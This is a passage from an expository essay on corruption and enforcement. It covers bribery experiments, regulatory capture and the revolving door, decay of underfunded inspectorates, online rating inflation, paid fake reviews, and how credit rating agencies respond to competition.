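Partial transparency lowered contributions slightly, by about a third of a point, where leaders were weak and the fund paid little. Muthukrishna and colleagues think players learned that most leaders contributed little, which gave them less reason to contribute. Full transparency did no clear harm in the same setting, and with strong leaders and low returns it made up for almost all the damage from bribery. These results are a better argument for giving enforcers enough power to act on what people learn than for keeping enforcers' conduct secret.

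Participants who had lived in more corrupt countries were more willing to accept bribes as leaders, while those whose families came from such countries were less willing. The second effect came mainly from participants born in Canada.

### When officials can threaten honest people

The leaders in that experiment could fine anyone, including people who had contributed everything. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, tested whether this power matters. They distinguish collusive bribery, in which a guilty person pays to escape a fine, from harassment bribery, in which an official threatens to fine an innocent person.

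The experiment placed 244 students in Argentina in groups of three citizens and one official, and each group stayed together for 20 rounds. Citizens could contribute up to 20 points a round, and each point contributed gave 0.39 to every citizen and 0.13 to the official. In half the conditions, each citizen could then offer the official a bribe of 5 points. An official who accepted it could not fine that citizen that round.

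The rules on fines also varied. Under protective rules, a fine could not exceed what the citizen had withheld from the fund, so citizens who contributed fully could not be fined. Without protection, the official could take everything the citizen had earned in the first part of the round. Each fine cost the official 2 points, whatever its size.

Citizens contributed about 10 points on average when they had protection and couldn't bribe, but nearly 4 points less, a drop of almost 40 percent, when bribery was possible and they had no protection. Neither allowing bribery nor removing protection made a reliable difference on its own.

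The next table gives the average fine in the two conditions with bribery and shows why protection mattered. High contributors are those who gave at least their group's average.

| Citizen | Fine with protective rules | Fine without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributor, no bribe offered | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Low contributor, bribe offered | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| High contributor, no bribe offered | 1.2 | 4.5 |
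| High contributor, bribe offered | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without protection, generous citizens who didn't offer a bribe lost 4.5 points on average. Some officials may have wanted larger contributions, but citizens learned from the fines to offer bribes. High contributors offered bribes 56 percent of the time without protection and 33 percent of the time with it. Low contributors offered bribes about three-quarters of the time with or without protection.

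Bribery still changed behaviour under protective rules. Citizens who bribed contributed 4.0 points less than people in the condition with protection but no bribery, while those who didn't bribe contributed 3.5 points more. The average hardly changed, but honest citizens contributed a larger share of the total. Contributions also fell by between 0.15 and 0.19 points a round in both conditions with bribery, but not in the other two. Twenty rounds may therefore be too few to show the full harm of collusive bribery.

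Kessinger and Plotkin's model leaves out harassment bribery, in which a judge who can give anyone a bad reputation charges honest members for a good one. Frequent audits would deter this only if the auditors also investigated unjust verdicts or victims dared to report them. Freidin and colleagues see some merit in prosecuting only the official when an innocent person pays a bribe. They cite an earlier experiment in which this reduced bribery, but only when the official couldn't retaliate against the person who reported it.

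Administrators can also discourage contributions without taking bribes. *Inefficiency is worse for cooperation than corruption* (Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers, 2026) compared embezzlement with inefficiency in experimental games and found that inefficiency did more damage to cooperation.

### Crackdowns that end

Governments often respond to a bribery scandal with a burst of enforcement that they can't afford to continue. *Cracking Down on Bribery* (Banuri and Eckel, 2014) studied what happens after such a burst, with 96 students in the United States and 123 in Pakistan.

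Each group had a firm, an official and a citizen, who stayed together for 30 rounds. The firm could offer the official a bribe, and the official could do the firm a favour, which brought the firm 30 tokens but cost the citizen 35. In the first ten and last ten rounds, the citizen could not respond. In the middle ten, the citizen could spend up to 15 tokens on punishment, and each token spent took two from the firm or the official.

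| | Before the crackdown | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a bribe offer, United States | 72% | 33% | 63% |
| Rounds with a favour, United States | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Rounds with a bribe offer, Pakistan | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| Rounds with a favour, Pakistan | 56% | 44% | 47% |

The crackdown worked in the United States while it lasted. The declines in Pakistan were smaller and could be due to chance. Pakistani citizens spent less on punishing officials who had granted favours. After the crackdown ended, neither country differed reliably from its starting level.

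The bribe formula predicts this rebound. An official's smallest acceptable bribe depends on the current chance of exposure, so it falls as soon as enforcement weakens. The effects of a real crackdown might last longer because it can remove the worst offenders, whereas the same people stayed in their roles throughout this experiment. Participants also knew exactly when the threat of punishment had ended.

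Banuri and Eckel discuss slightly more encouraging evidence from Buenos Aires. When the city began to monitor what its hospitals paid for supplies, prices fell, which suggests that staff had been stealing through inflated purchases. Prices rose again as monitoring weakened, but not to their old level. The researchers who studied the hospitals attributed the lasting improvement to continued monitoring and better pay, the two factors that determine the smallest bribe in the tax model.

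### Who sets the chance of an audit

Kessinger and Plotkin give a formula for how much auditing is enough to deter bribery, but they assume a fixed chance of exposure and don't model the auditors or explain why auditors would be honest. A corrupt judge could share a bribe with the auditor, so the auditors need watching too, perhaps in a circle like Hurwicz's guards.

Officials who control the audit rate have a reason to keep it low. Boly and Gillanders (2018), in *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality*, tested this in Nairobi with participants mainly from the city's university. Two officials each managed money for a social project. Money that reached a project doubled, but the officials could keep some for themselves. In two conditions, one official chose the chance of detection, from 0 to 30 percent. An embezzler who was caught lost both the stolen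 money and the salary.

Officials, even those who weren't stealing, chose a lower chance of detection when it applied to them as well as to their partner. Equal treatment under the law thus weakened enforcement, though the average detection rate officials chose for themselves was still above zero.

Embezzlement was lower when the experimenters set the detection rate at 30 percent for both officials. Boly and Gillanders suggest that the power to choose the rate may corrupt people. However, 30 percent was the highest rate the officials could choose, so stricter detection may explain some of the difference. An outside body could set a high rate for real officials if it had no money of its own to hide and the officials couldn't cut its budget.

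## Capture by organised interests and gradual decay

An industry has legal ways to influence its regulator, even if audits catch every bribe. Firms can donate to election campaigns, supply the figures the regulator relies on, or hire its staff when they leave. An enforcement body can also stop working without any outside influence, as its budget shrinks and its rules go out of date.

### Five firms and ten million customers

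Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors earns five firms $2 million a year each and, by raising prices, costs ten million customers $2 a year each. The customers lose $20 million in total, twice what the firms gain, and would win a vote in which everyone knew the facts. But $2 million is enough for a firm to pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while finding out about the rule would take a customer more trouble than $2 is worth.

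In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the smaller side often wins. Influence over policy is a public good for everyone who wants the same policy. If a campaign for the rule costs 1 million, one firm could pay the full cost and still come out 1 million ahead, even if the other four gave nothing. A campaign against the rule at the same price would cost each customer only 0.1, but one customer's failure to pay would hardly affect the outcome. Members of small groups can also see more easily who isn't paying, as Heckelman (2007) notes in *Explaining the Rain*, a review of research on Olson's ideas. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, such as cheap insurance for members only or social pressure on those who don't join.

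*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that larger groups can have the advantage if the burden of lobbying rises steeply with each person's effort. It is enough for the burden to quadruple when effort doubles, because many people can then each do a little easily. In that case, if each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, the ten million customers would together make about 1.4 times as much effort as the five firms, and the firms would win 41 percent of the time. However, this assumes that a tiny effort is almost no burden. Customers who need an hour to understand the rule before they can oppose it will probably do nothing.

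### What industries want from the state

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), applied this reasoning to regulators. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions. A legislator who refuses special favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to support a rival at the next election, while the voters the legislator protected have each saved too little to notice. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on Stigler's article, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although many people associate it with him.

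Stigler also explained why industries often prefer restrictions on competitors to cash. A subsidy of 10 million gives five firms 2 million each, but if it attracts five more firms, each gets only 1 million. A rule against new entrants avoids this. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

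To test the theory, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so railways had more reason to oppose them in states where the average rail haul was short. Those states did have stricter limits. Limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks and where roads were better. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks.

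But a regulator concerned only with the public interest would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Stigler thought it useless to lecture regulators about their duty. He wanted to change the political support behind them and to reward them for something other than serving the industry they regulate.

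### A regulator who keeps quiet

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, calculate how large such a reward must be. In their model, Congress pays a monopoly to produce something but doesn't know whether the firm's costs are naturally low or high. A low-cost firm can profit by pretending to be a high-cost one, because it can meet a high-cost firm's targets with less effort.

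An agency investigates a firm's costs and sometimes finds proof of what they are. It can then show Congress the proof or say that it found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. If Congress sees proof that costs are low, it tightens the terms and the firm loses its easy profit. A low-cost firm will therefore offer the agency favours in return for its silence.

Suppose silence is worth 10 million to the firm. Favours are a wasteful form of payment, since bribes risk prosecution and officials may value expensive hospitality at less than its price. If the firm has to spend 4 to give the agency something worth 1, its best offer is worth 2.5 million. To get the evidence, Congress must pay the agency at least

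firm's profit from silence / firm's cost of providing favours worth 1

on top of its normal income. The agency receives this extra pay only when it proves that costs are low.

Congress can reduce the necessary reward by making favours more expensive. If strict limits on gifts and later jobs raise the cost from 4 to 5, a reward of 2 million is enough. Congress can also reduce the profit from silence by reimbursing more of what a supposedly high-cost firm spends and paying it less for saving money, so that a low-cost firm gains less by pretending to have high costs. If the profit from silence falls to 6 million and favours still cost 4, the reward can fall to 1.5 million. But a firm that really has high costs then has less reason to reduce them.

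Limiting discretion works in a similar way. In another version of the model, a firm serves two groups of customers, one of which costs more to supply. That group may pay the firm to misreport which group is which. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to require a single price. Some customers then pay a little too much, but neither group can gain from a false report.

A second organised group doesn't necessarily keep the first in check. Laffont and Tirole consider environmentalists who want a polluting firm to produce less. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, it settles for lower output from a high-cost firm. The environmentalists therefore benefit if the agency conceals that costs are high, while the firm benefits if the agency conceals that they are low. In the model, better-organised environmentalists increase the firm's profit if Congress can't do without the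 firm. If they instead want the firm to install pollution-reducing equipment, they gain from disclosure and have no reason to silence the agency. Laffont and Tirole add that consumer groups can help by providing their own information and monitoring the agency. A competing watchdog is therefore useful if it has its own evidence or gains from disclosure.

Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which they call an oversimplification. If Stigler is right, legislators may prefer not to see the agency's evidence, even though they are supposed to reward the agency for providing it.

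### Evidence from the revolving door

People often infer capture from a friendly relationship or a decision that pleased an industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that such allegations often rest on weak evidence. A decision in the industry's favour may be correct. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that the word "capture" makes close contact between regulator and industry look improper. Firms often have information that nobody else has, and they share it more readily with a regulator they trust.

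Researchers have therefore looked for situations that change officials' incentives and little else. One such incentive comes from the revolving door, the movement of officials into jobs with the firms they regulated. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that a firm may prefer to offer jobs instead of bribes because hiring is public, so other regulators can see that the firm rewards leniency.

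Senior American federal employees may not contact their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. The ban applies only above a certain salary, $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll records covering 22 million employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. In those agencies, an estimated 49 percent of regulators held back their pay to avoid the ban, giving up 7.4 percent on average. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was exempt until 2014, and its salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

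These results show that officials care about future jobs, but not that the hope of getting one makes them lenient. To test whether it does, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold. After 2014, those above it, whose outside prospects had worsened, increased their enforcement actions relative to those below. This fits the idea that the hope of a job encourages leniency. But the share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 percent, so the few who stayed above it may never have planned to leave.

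According to the researchers' model, changing the ban would have little effect on leniency. A two-year ban would reduce it by 0.5 percent, partly because more people would keep their salaries below the threshold, while abolishing the ban would increase it by 1.7 percent.

Prosecutors show a similar pattern. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) found that federal prosecutors who later joined private practice had treated corporate defendants more leniently than colleagues who stayed. The difference was clearest in cases involving large law firms, which are likely future employers. This pattern doesn't prove that ambition caused the leniency, because law firms may attract prosecutors who already sympathise with companies. Toughness can also help a prosecutor's career. Miller and Curry quote a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, who thinks the career benefits of convicting senior executives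 outweigh any influence of the revolving door.

Former officials also bring useful knowledge. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio found that more than half of the 12,869 firms they studied had a former agency official in a top position. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left an agency within the past two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the officials' knowledge, but the simpler contracts were also more likely to be renegotiated at the government's expense.

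Laws that restrict the revolving door also have drawbacks. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared American states that began restricting legislators' later jobs at different times. Under these laws, fewer new candidates ran for office and more elections went uncontested. De Chiara and Schwarz find that making a regulator's permission to take an industry job depend on what the regulator reported is usually better than banning such jobs altogether.

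### Whether interest groups slow down whole countries

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson examined what happens as a society accumulates small organised interest groups. A small group that campaigns for economic growth pays the whole cost of the campaign but receives only a small part of the gain, because growth benefits nearly everyone. If the group campaigns instead for a special rule in its own favour, it can keep everything it wins while others bear most of the harm.

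A group behaves differently if it includes much of society. Suppose the people who profit from the five firms make up a share *s* of the customers. Their net gain from the rule, in millions, is then

10 − 20*s*

so they would oppose the rule if they were more than half of all customers.

Even small groups take time to organise, so Olson expected stable societies to accumulate them, become slower to adopt new technology, and grow more slowly. Wars and revolutions can destroy these groups and allow faster growth, although constant upheaval creates new opportunities for them. Olson tested the idea on American states, measuring a state's age from statehood or, for the defeated Confederate states, from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more trade union members and slower income growth. But the southern states, which counted as young, had started out poorer, so they may have grown faster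 simply because they were catching up.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 later works and found that most supported Olson, though few directly tested whether groups accumulate in stable societies. In *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007) counted interest groups in 86 countries and found that those with more groups grew more slowly.

Other results are less favourable to the theory. Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, measured group strength by union membership in 48 American states. Higher membership was associated with faster long-run growth up to 15.8 percent of employees, and with slower growth above that level. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, argue that associations can improve economic performance. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined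 the statistical tests and suggested that the theory is too broad for such methods to settle.

*The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, a Mercatus Center study, estimates that 10 percent more regulatory restrictions reduce a typical state's growth by about a seventh. It uses the age of American states to isolate the effect of regulation, on the grounds that older states have accumulated more rules. The estimate therefore relies on Olson's theory and can't independently confirm it. Overall, the evidence that organised groups can obtain costly rules is stronger than the evidence that they cause nations to decline.

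### How decay differs from capture

An honest agency can become ineffective without any group trying to control it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency's budget determines how often it discovers the truth. Suppose it always reports honestly and finds proof against a low-cost firm 80 percent of the time. The firm then keeps its easy profit of 10 million in one case in five, or 2 million on average. If budget cuts halve the rate of discovery and Congress leaves the firm's terms unchanged, the average rises to 6 million, and the firm benefits as it would from capture.

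Experienced staff may leave even if the budget stays the same. In the study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, officials who kept their pay below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their peers and were also more likely to leave government. An agency without its own experts may come to accept the industry's figures because it can't check them.

Rules can also stop fitting the conduct they govern. If a violation saves a firm 500, a fine of 1,000 that it is sure to face will deter it. Once prices have tripled, the violation saves 1,500 and the same fine no longer deters it. The legislature could raise the fine, but firms that profit from the old one will lobby against the change, so decay can turn into capture.

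One way to distinguish capture from gradual decay is to look at who benefits. An agency that lacks money or expertise tends to miss violations by all kinds of firms. A captured agency may be lenient with established firms but strict with newcomers, as Stigler's account of entry controls would predict. This test fails if the industry has lobbied for budget cuts, because the captured agency then looks neglected.

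### How success leads to neglect

Enforcement can also decay because it deters violations. Suppose each of 100 factories could save 100,000 a year by dumping waste, which would do 300,000 of damage. The fine is 1 million, and an inspectorate with a budget of 4 million would catch 16 percent of dumpers. A factory that dumped would pay 160,000 in fines on average, more than it saved, so no factory dumps. Legislators see an agency that spends 4 million a year and finds no dumping, so they cut its budget by 10 percent each year. The chance of catching a dumper falls in proportion.

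| Cuts so far | Budget | Chance of catching a dumper | Average fine for dumping | Factories that gain by dumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 million | 16.0% | 160,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.24 million | 13.0% | 130,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.62 million | 10.5% | 105,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.36 million | 9.4% | 94,000 | 100 |

The first four cuts do no visible harm, so after each one the old budget seems to have been too large. After the fifth, every factory gains by dumping. The cuts save 1.64 million a year, and the damage can reach 30 million.

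Few voters will object to the early cuts. As Stigler observed, the political system ignores weak preferences, and people who haven't seen pollution for years have little reason to care about inspectors, whereas the factories would save 10 million a year between them without any enforcement. Once the pollution becomes obvious, voters demand action and the legislature restores the budget. Dumping stops, people forget about it, and the cuts begin again.

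Real factories don't know the exact chance of getting caught, so dumping would probably spread gradually as some firms got away with it, giving the public some warning. Recovery would also be slower, because firms would need time to notice that inspectors were back and new inspectors would need training. In the tax model described earlier, restoring compliance after a collapse took a larger budget than maintaining it.

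The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of whether an agency deserves its budget. A better measure is how many planted violations its inspectors catch, because that number falls after the first budget cut. The legislature could also guarantee the agency's funding for several years at a time, but voters would then find it harder to cut off the money if an industry captured the agency.

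## Reputation systems and rating agencies that compete for customers

Review sites and credit rating agencies earn their money from customers, so no legislature can cut their budgets. But customers who dislike a rating can switch to a competitor, and the people who give the ratings have their own reasons to be generous.

### When almost everyone gets five stars

Suppose 80 of 100 freelance programmers are good and 20 are poor. If clients give five stars only to the good ones, a new client can rely on the score completely. If clients also give five stars to 15 of the poor ones, 84 percent of the 95 programmers with a perfect score are good, which is only slightly better than the 80 percent chance of finding a good one at random.

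*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) documents rising ratings in a large online labour market and four other marketplaces. In the labour market, the average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs rated five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent. On Airbnb, almost 95 percent of hosts average between 4.5 and 5 stars, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024).

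To check whether the workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues used a second question, which the platform began asking employers in April 2013 with a promise to keep the answers private. About 15 percent of employers privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, yet fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 28 percent publicly gave at least four stars. The platform later asked for private scores out of ten, which fell over several months while public scores for the same jobs rose.

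The researchers also trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments. Later comments were more positive, but not enough to explain the higher ratings. More than half of the increase over six years came from employers lowering their standards.

Employers said they feared retaliation or didn't want to harm the worker, which explains why ratings are high but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that how bad a rating looks depends on the ratings everyone else receives. Between 2014 and 2016, only about 9 percent of jobs got four stars or fewer. An employer who would once have given an adequate worker four stars now gives five, because four would do real damage. This raises the average and makes four stars look even worse.

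The platform then unintentionally tested this explanation. After ten months, it began showing the private scores to prospective employers in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, while the written comments hardly changed. At that pace, the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years. Scores inflated despite the anonymity because employers still knew that a low score would hurt someone.

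An honest bad rating protects strangers but burdens the rater, so a rater who withholds it resembles a contributor who leaves punishment to others. Changing the rating scale can reduce the resulting inflation. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, Garg and Johari (2019) found that ratings were less inflated when the scale used answer choices such as "the best I have ever hired". Employers find that harder to say about every worker, though they might learn to.

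### Reviews for sale

Some Amazon sellers pay people to buy their products and post positive reviews. Because the purchases are real, Amazon can't detect the fraud by checking that the reviewer bought the item. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) uses data collected by hand from private Facebook groups where sellers recruit these reviewers.

Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, an overview of this research by He and colleagues, reports that ratings and review numbers rose significantly but briefly. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of manipulation from that of other promotion, and found that manipulation had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and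 the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, evidently because many buyers had paid for something worse than they expected.

New products need the fewest fake reviews to raise their ratings. A product with 20 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars needs 20 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.25, while a product with 2,000 honest reviews at the same average needs 2,000. Rating inflation also tempts sellers to use fake reviews, because an honest 4.2 looks poor next to rivals with 4.8. Raising a 4.2 to 4.8 takes three fake five-star reviews for every honest review.

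Language models can now write convincing reviews at almost no cost, which makes it harder to recognise fakes by their wording. The pattern of who reviews what may be more reliable evidence. Sellers who buy reviews have to recruit from a relatively small number of people, a researcher told Nautilus, so the same reviewers turn up together on one product after another. Fraudsters still need customer accounts and purchases, which a language model doesn't supply. These patterns would become less reliable evidence if fraudsters could run thousands of believable accounts automatically.

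Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) describes Amazon's action against the Facebook groups. But a marketplace earns commission on sales that fake reviews bring in, so it may not search for them as hard as its customers would like. Lawmakers have begun to change that incentive. Since October 2024, an American federal rule has banned the purchase and sale of fake reviews, including those written by AI. Since April 2025, British law has also required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes.

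### Agencies that the rated firms pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to default. Many pension funds may hold only bonds above a certain grade, and insurers need less capital to back highly rated bonds. Agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings. In the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was making it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, agencies switched to charging the issuers, the firms that sell the bonds (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Unlike the tax-funded judge described earlier, an agency now depends for its income on the firms it rates.

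Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model the consequences. An issuer asks for a rating, looks at it, and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for the agency's interest in pleasing issuers, while others take ratings at face value. If the agency's analysis suggests that an investment is bad, it can still call it good. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults, and then they ignore the agency's future ratings. The agency gains by inflating a rating when

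fee > *e* × *p* × *ρ*

where *e* is the chance that its analysis is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *ρ* is the value of its future business. This is the bribe formula again, with a default in place of an audit. The table assumes that the analysis is right 90 percent of the time.

| Situation | Future business at stake | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Inflation pays if the fee exceeds |
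|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, normal times | 100 million | 20% | 18 million |
| One agency, boom | 100 million | 5% | 4.5 million |
| A rival takes half the business, normal times | 50 million | 20% | 9 million |
| A rival takes half the business, boom | 50 million | 5% | 2.25 million |

A rival gives a rating agency less to lose, but also lowers the fee the agency can charge, because a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first. In a two-period version of the model, the two effects cancel exactly.

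Competition does harm in the model even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly approves a bad investment 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one agency approves a bad investment is then 36 percent with two agencies and 49 percent with three. The issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors don't ask about the others. Bolton and colleagues call this ratings shopping. They find that, when enough investors are trusting, two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one.

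Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates. But in the model, competition can achieve this only if few investors are trusting and the second rating adds little information. Neither agency can then earn enough from a false rating to risk its reputation.

Bolton and colleagues also consider remedies. If issuers pay before they see the rating, agencies have no reason to inflate it. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement with the three largest agencies in 2008. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so agencies would also have to publish every rating an issuer paid for. But an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do careful research, so a regulator would need to check its methods.

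### The growth of Fitch

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Fitch, a third agency, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. The increase was modest. A typical rise in competition moved about one firm in five up by one step, or one in nine after further adjustments. The older agencies' ratings also explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, firms with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with high ("investment") grades when Fitch's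 share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Reputation is a weak restraint in this market anyway, since a bond may mature 10 or 20 years after its first rating.

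Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else about an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised that industry's ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had favoured booming industries or ones where defaults were hard to predict. But when Bae, Kang and Wang adjusted for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that Fitch's growth inflated ratings is therefore disputed.

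The effect of competition on ratings may also depend on which agency is competing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

### An entrant with stricter standards

A.M. Best had been the only agency rating American insurers for decades when S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P required higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. Even so, the number of property insurers with a full S&P rating grew from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade.

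Insurers bought S&P's stricter rating because A.M. Best's grades were broad. An insurer near the top of a grade looked no safer to customers than one near the bottom, and a second rating from a lenient agency wouldn't have changed that. Doherty and colleagues found that the better insurers within each grade were the ones that sought ratings from S&P. A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information.

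This worked because customers cared about the difference. Brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer with an A.M. Best rating below A−, and corporate customers usually insist on a high rating. Weak insurers could do without an S&P rating, but they couldn't use one to hide their existing rating.

A rating agency that charges the firms it rates isn't necessarily more lenient than a public authority. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital rules do.

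### Why users stay on a platform that has got worse

In the cases discussed so far, dissatisfied customers could take their business elsewhere. Users of an online marketplace often can't do this alone because of network effects. The marketplace is useful to each of them only because the others are there.

Suppose each seller on a marketplace gains 10 a month from trading with everyone else and another 3 from a record of good ratings. Both gains are proportional to the number of people using the site. The owner then adds fees and advertisements that cost each seller 4 a month, which leaves them with 9. If everyone moved to a new site without these costs, each seller would start with 10 and could rebuild their ratings. But a seller who moves alone has nobody to trade with and gets 0.

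Data portability and interoperability could make it easier to leave a service. Portability lets users take their records with them, and interoperability lets them deal with people on other services, as people with different email providers do.

| What the law or the platforms allow | Largest monthly cost a lone seller will put up with | Share of users who must move before others gain by following, if the cost is 4 |
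|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 39% |
| Portable ratings only | 13 | 35% |
| Interoperability only | 3 | None |
| Both | 0 | None |

Letting sellers take their ratings to another platform does not by itself help the first seller to leave, because a good reputation is useless without customers. Once some sellers have begun to leave, portable ratings make it only slightly easier for others to follow. Interoperability between platforms matters much more, although some sellers still tolerate a degree of bad treatment because they would lose their ratings if they left.

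European law gives people the right to take data they gave one company to another, but this probably doesn't cover ratings they received from others. The European Union also requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask. No similar rule lets a seller on one marketplace deal with customers on another.

Portable ratings would let sellers take their good ratings to a new site and leave the bad ones behind, just as issuers bury ratings they dislike. A 4.8 from a site where the average is 4.9 also means less than a 4.8 from a stricter site. If all sites accepted each other's scores, sellers would build their reputations wherever it was easiest, much as companies can register in a lenient jurisdiction. A common register could prevent both problems by recording all of a seller's ratings and how generous each site usually is.

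### Cory Doctorow's account of decline

The writer Cory Doctorow popularised the word "enshittification" for a process he thinks many platforms go through. A platform first treats users well to attract them. Once users find it hard to leave, the platform exploits them to benefit advertisers and sellers. When those businesses also depend on the platform, its owner exploits both groups and keeps the gains.

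The strongest evidence that a dominant platform can let quality fall without losing money comes from an American court case. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The judge cited a 2020 internal study that found Google wouldn't lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. This doesn't show that Google deliberately let quality fall.

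Rating inflation fits Doctorow's account less well. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, ratings rose fastest, by about half a star, in 2007, the first year of their data. Employers lowered their standards, and the platform tried to get franker answers from them. If Becker and Milbourn are right, credit ratings deteriorated for the opposite of Doctorow's reason, because issuers had more choice of agency and each agency had less to lose.

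Doctorow's explanation therefore works best for decisions a platform's owner makes, such as what fees to charge and how many ads to show. A rater can also become less accurate because the people it rates are free to leave, and making it easier to leave would then reduce its accuracy further.

### When competition favours accurate judges

Competition improves an evaluator when the people who choose it want accurate evaluations and soon learn whether they got them. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found competition among stock analysts beneficial. Investors pay for the analysts' work indirectly and can check their short-term predictions.

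It also helps if the people being rated can't suppress bad ratings. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), more competition increases rating inflation when issuers pay for ratings and decide whether to publish them, but reduces it if agencies can publish ratings that nobody asked for. If a third party pays, all agencies report truthfully.

Competition favors lenient raters when those who choose them gain from leniency and others bear the risk. This can happen even when the buyers of an investment choose the agency, as a dispute over private credit ratings shows. These ratings go only to the issuer and a few investors. American life insurers' holdings of privately rated investments have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, according to Institutional Investor. A high rating lets the issuer borrow more cheaply and the insurer hold less capital. The insurer's policyholders bear part of the risk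 but don't see the rating.

Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia Business School concluded that private ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA, one of the agencies, disputes the study's methods, according to Rosanes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. The American insurance regulators' association had earlier compared private ratings of 109 securities with its own staff's assessments and found that the private ratings were about three steps higher on average. The Royal Gazette reports that the association retracted the review after the industry objected.

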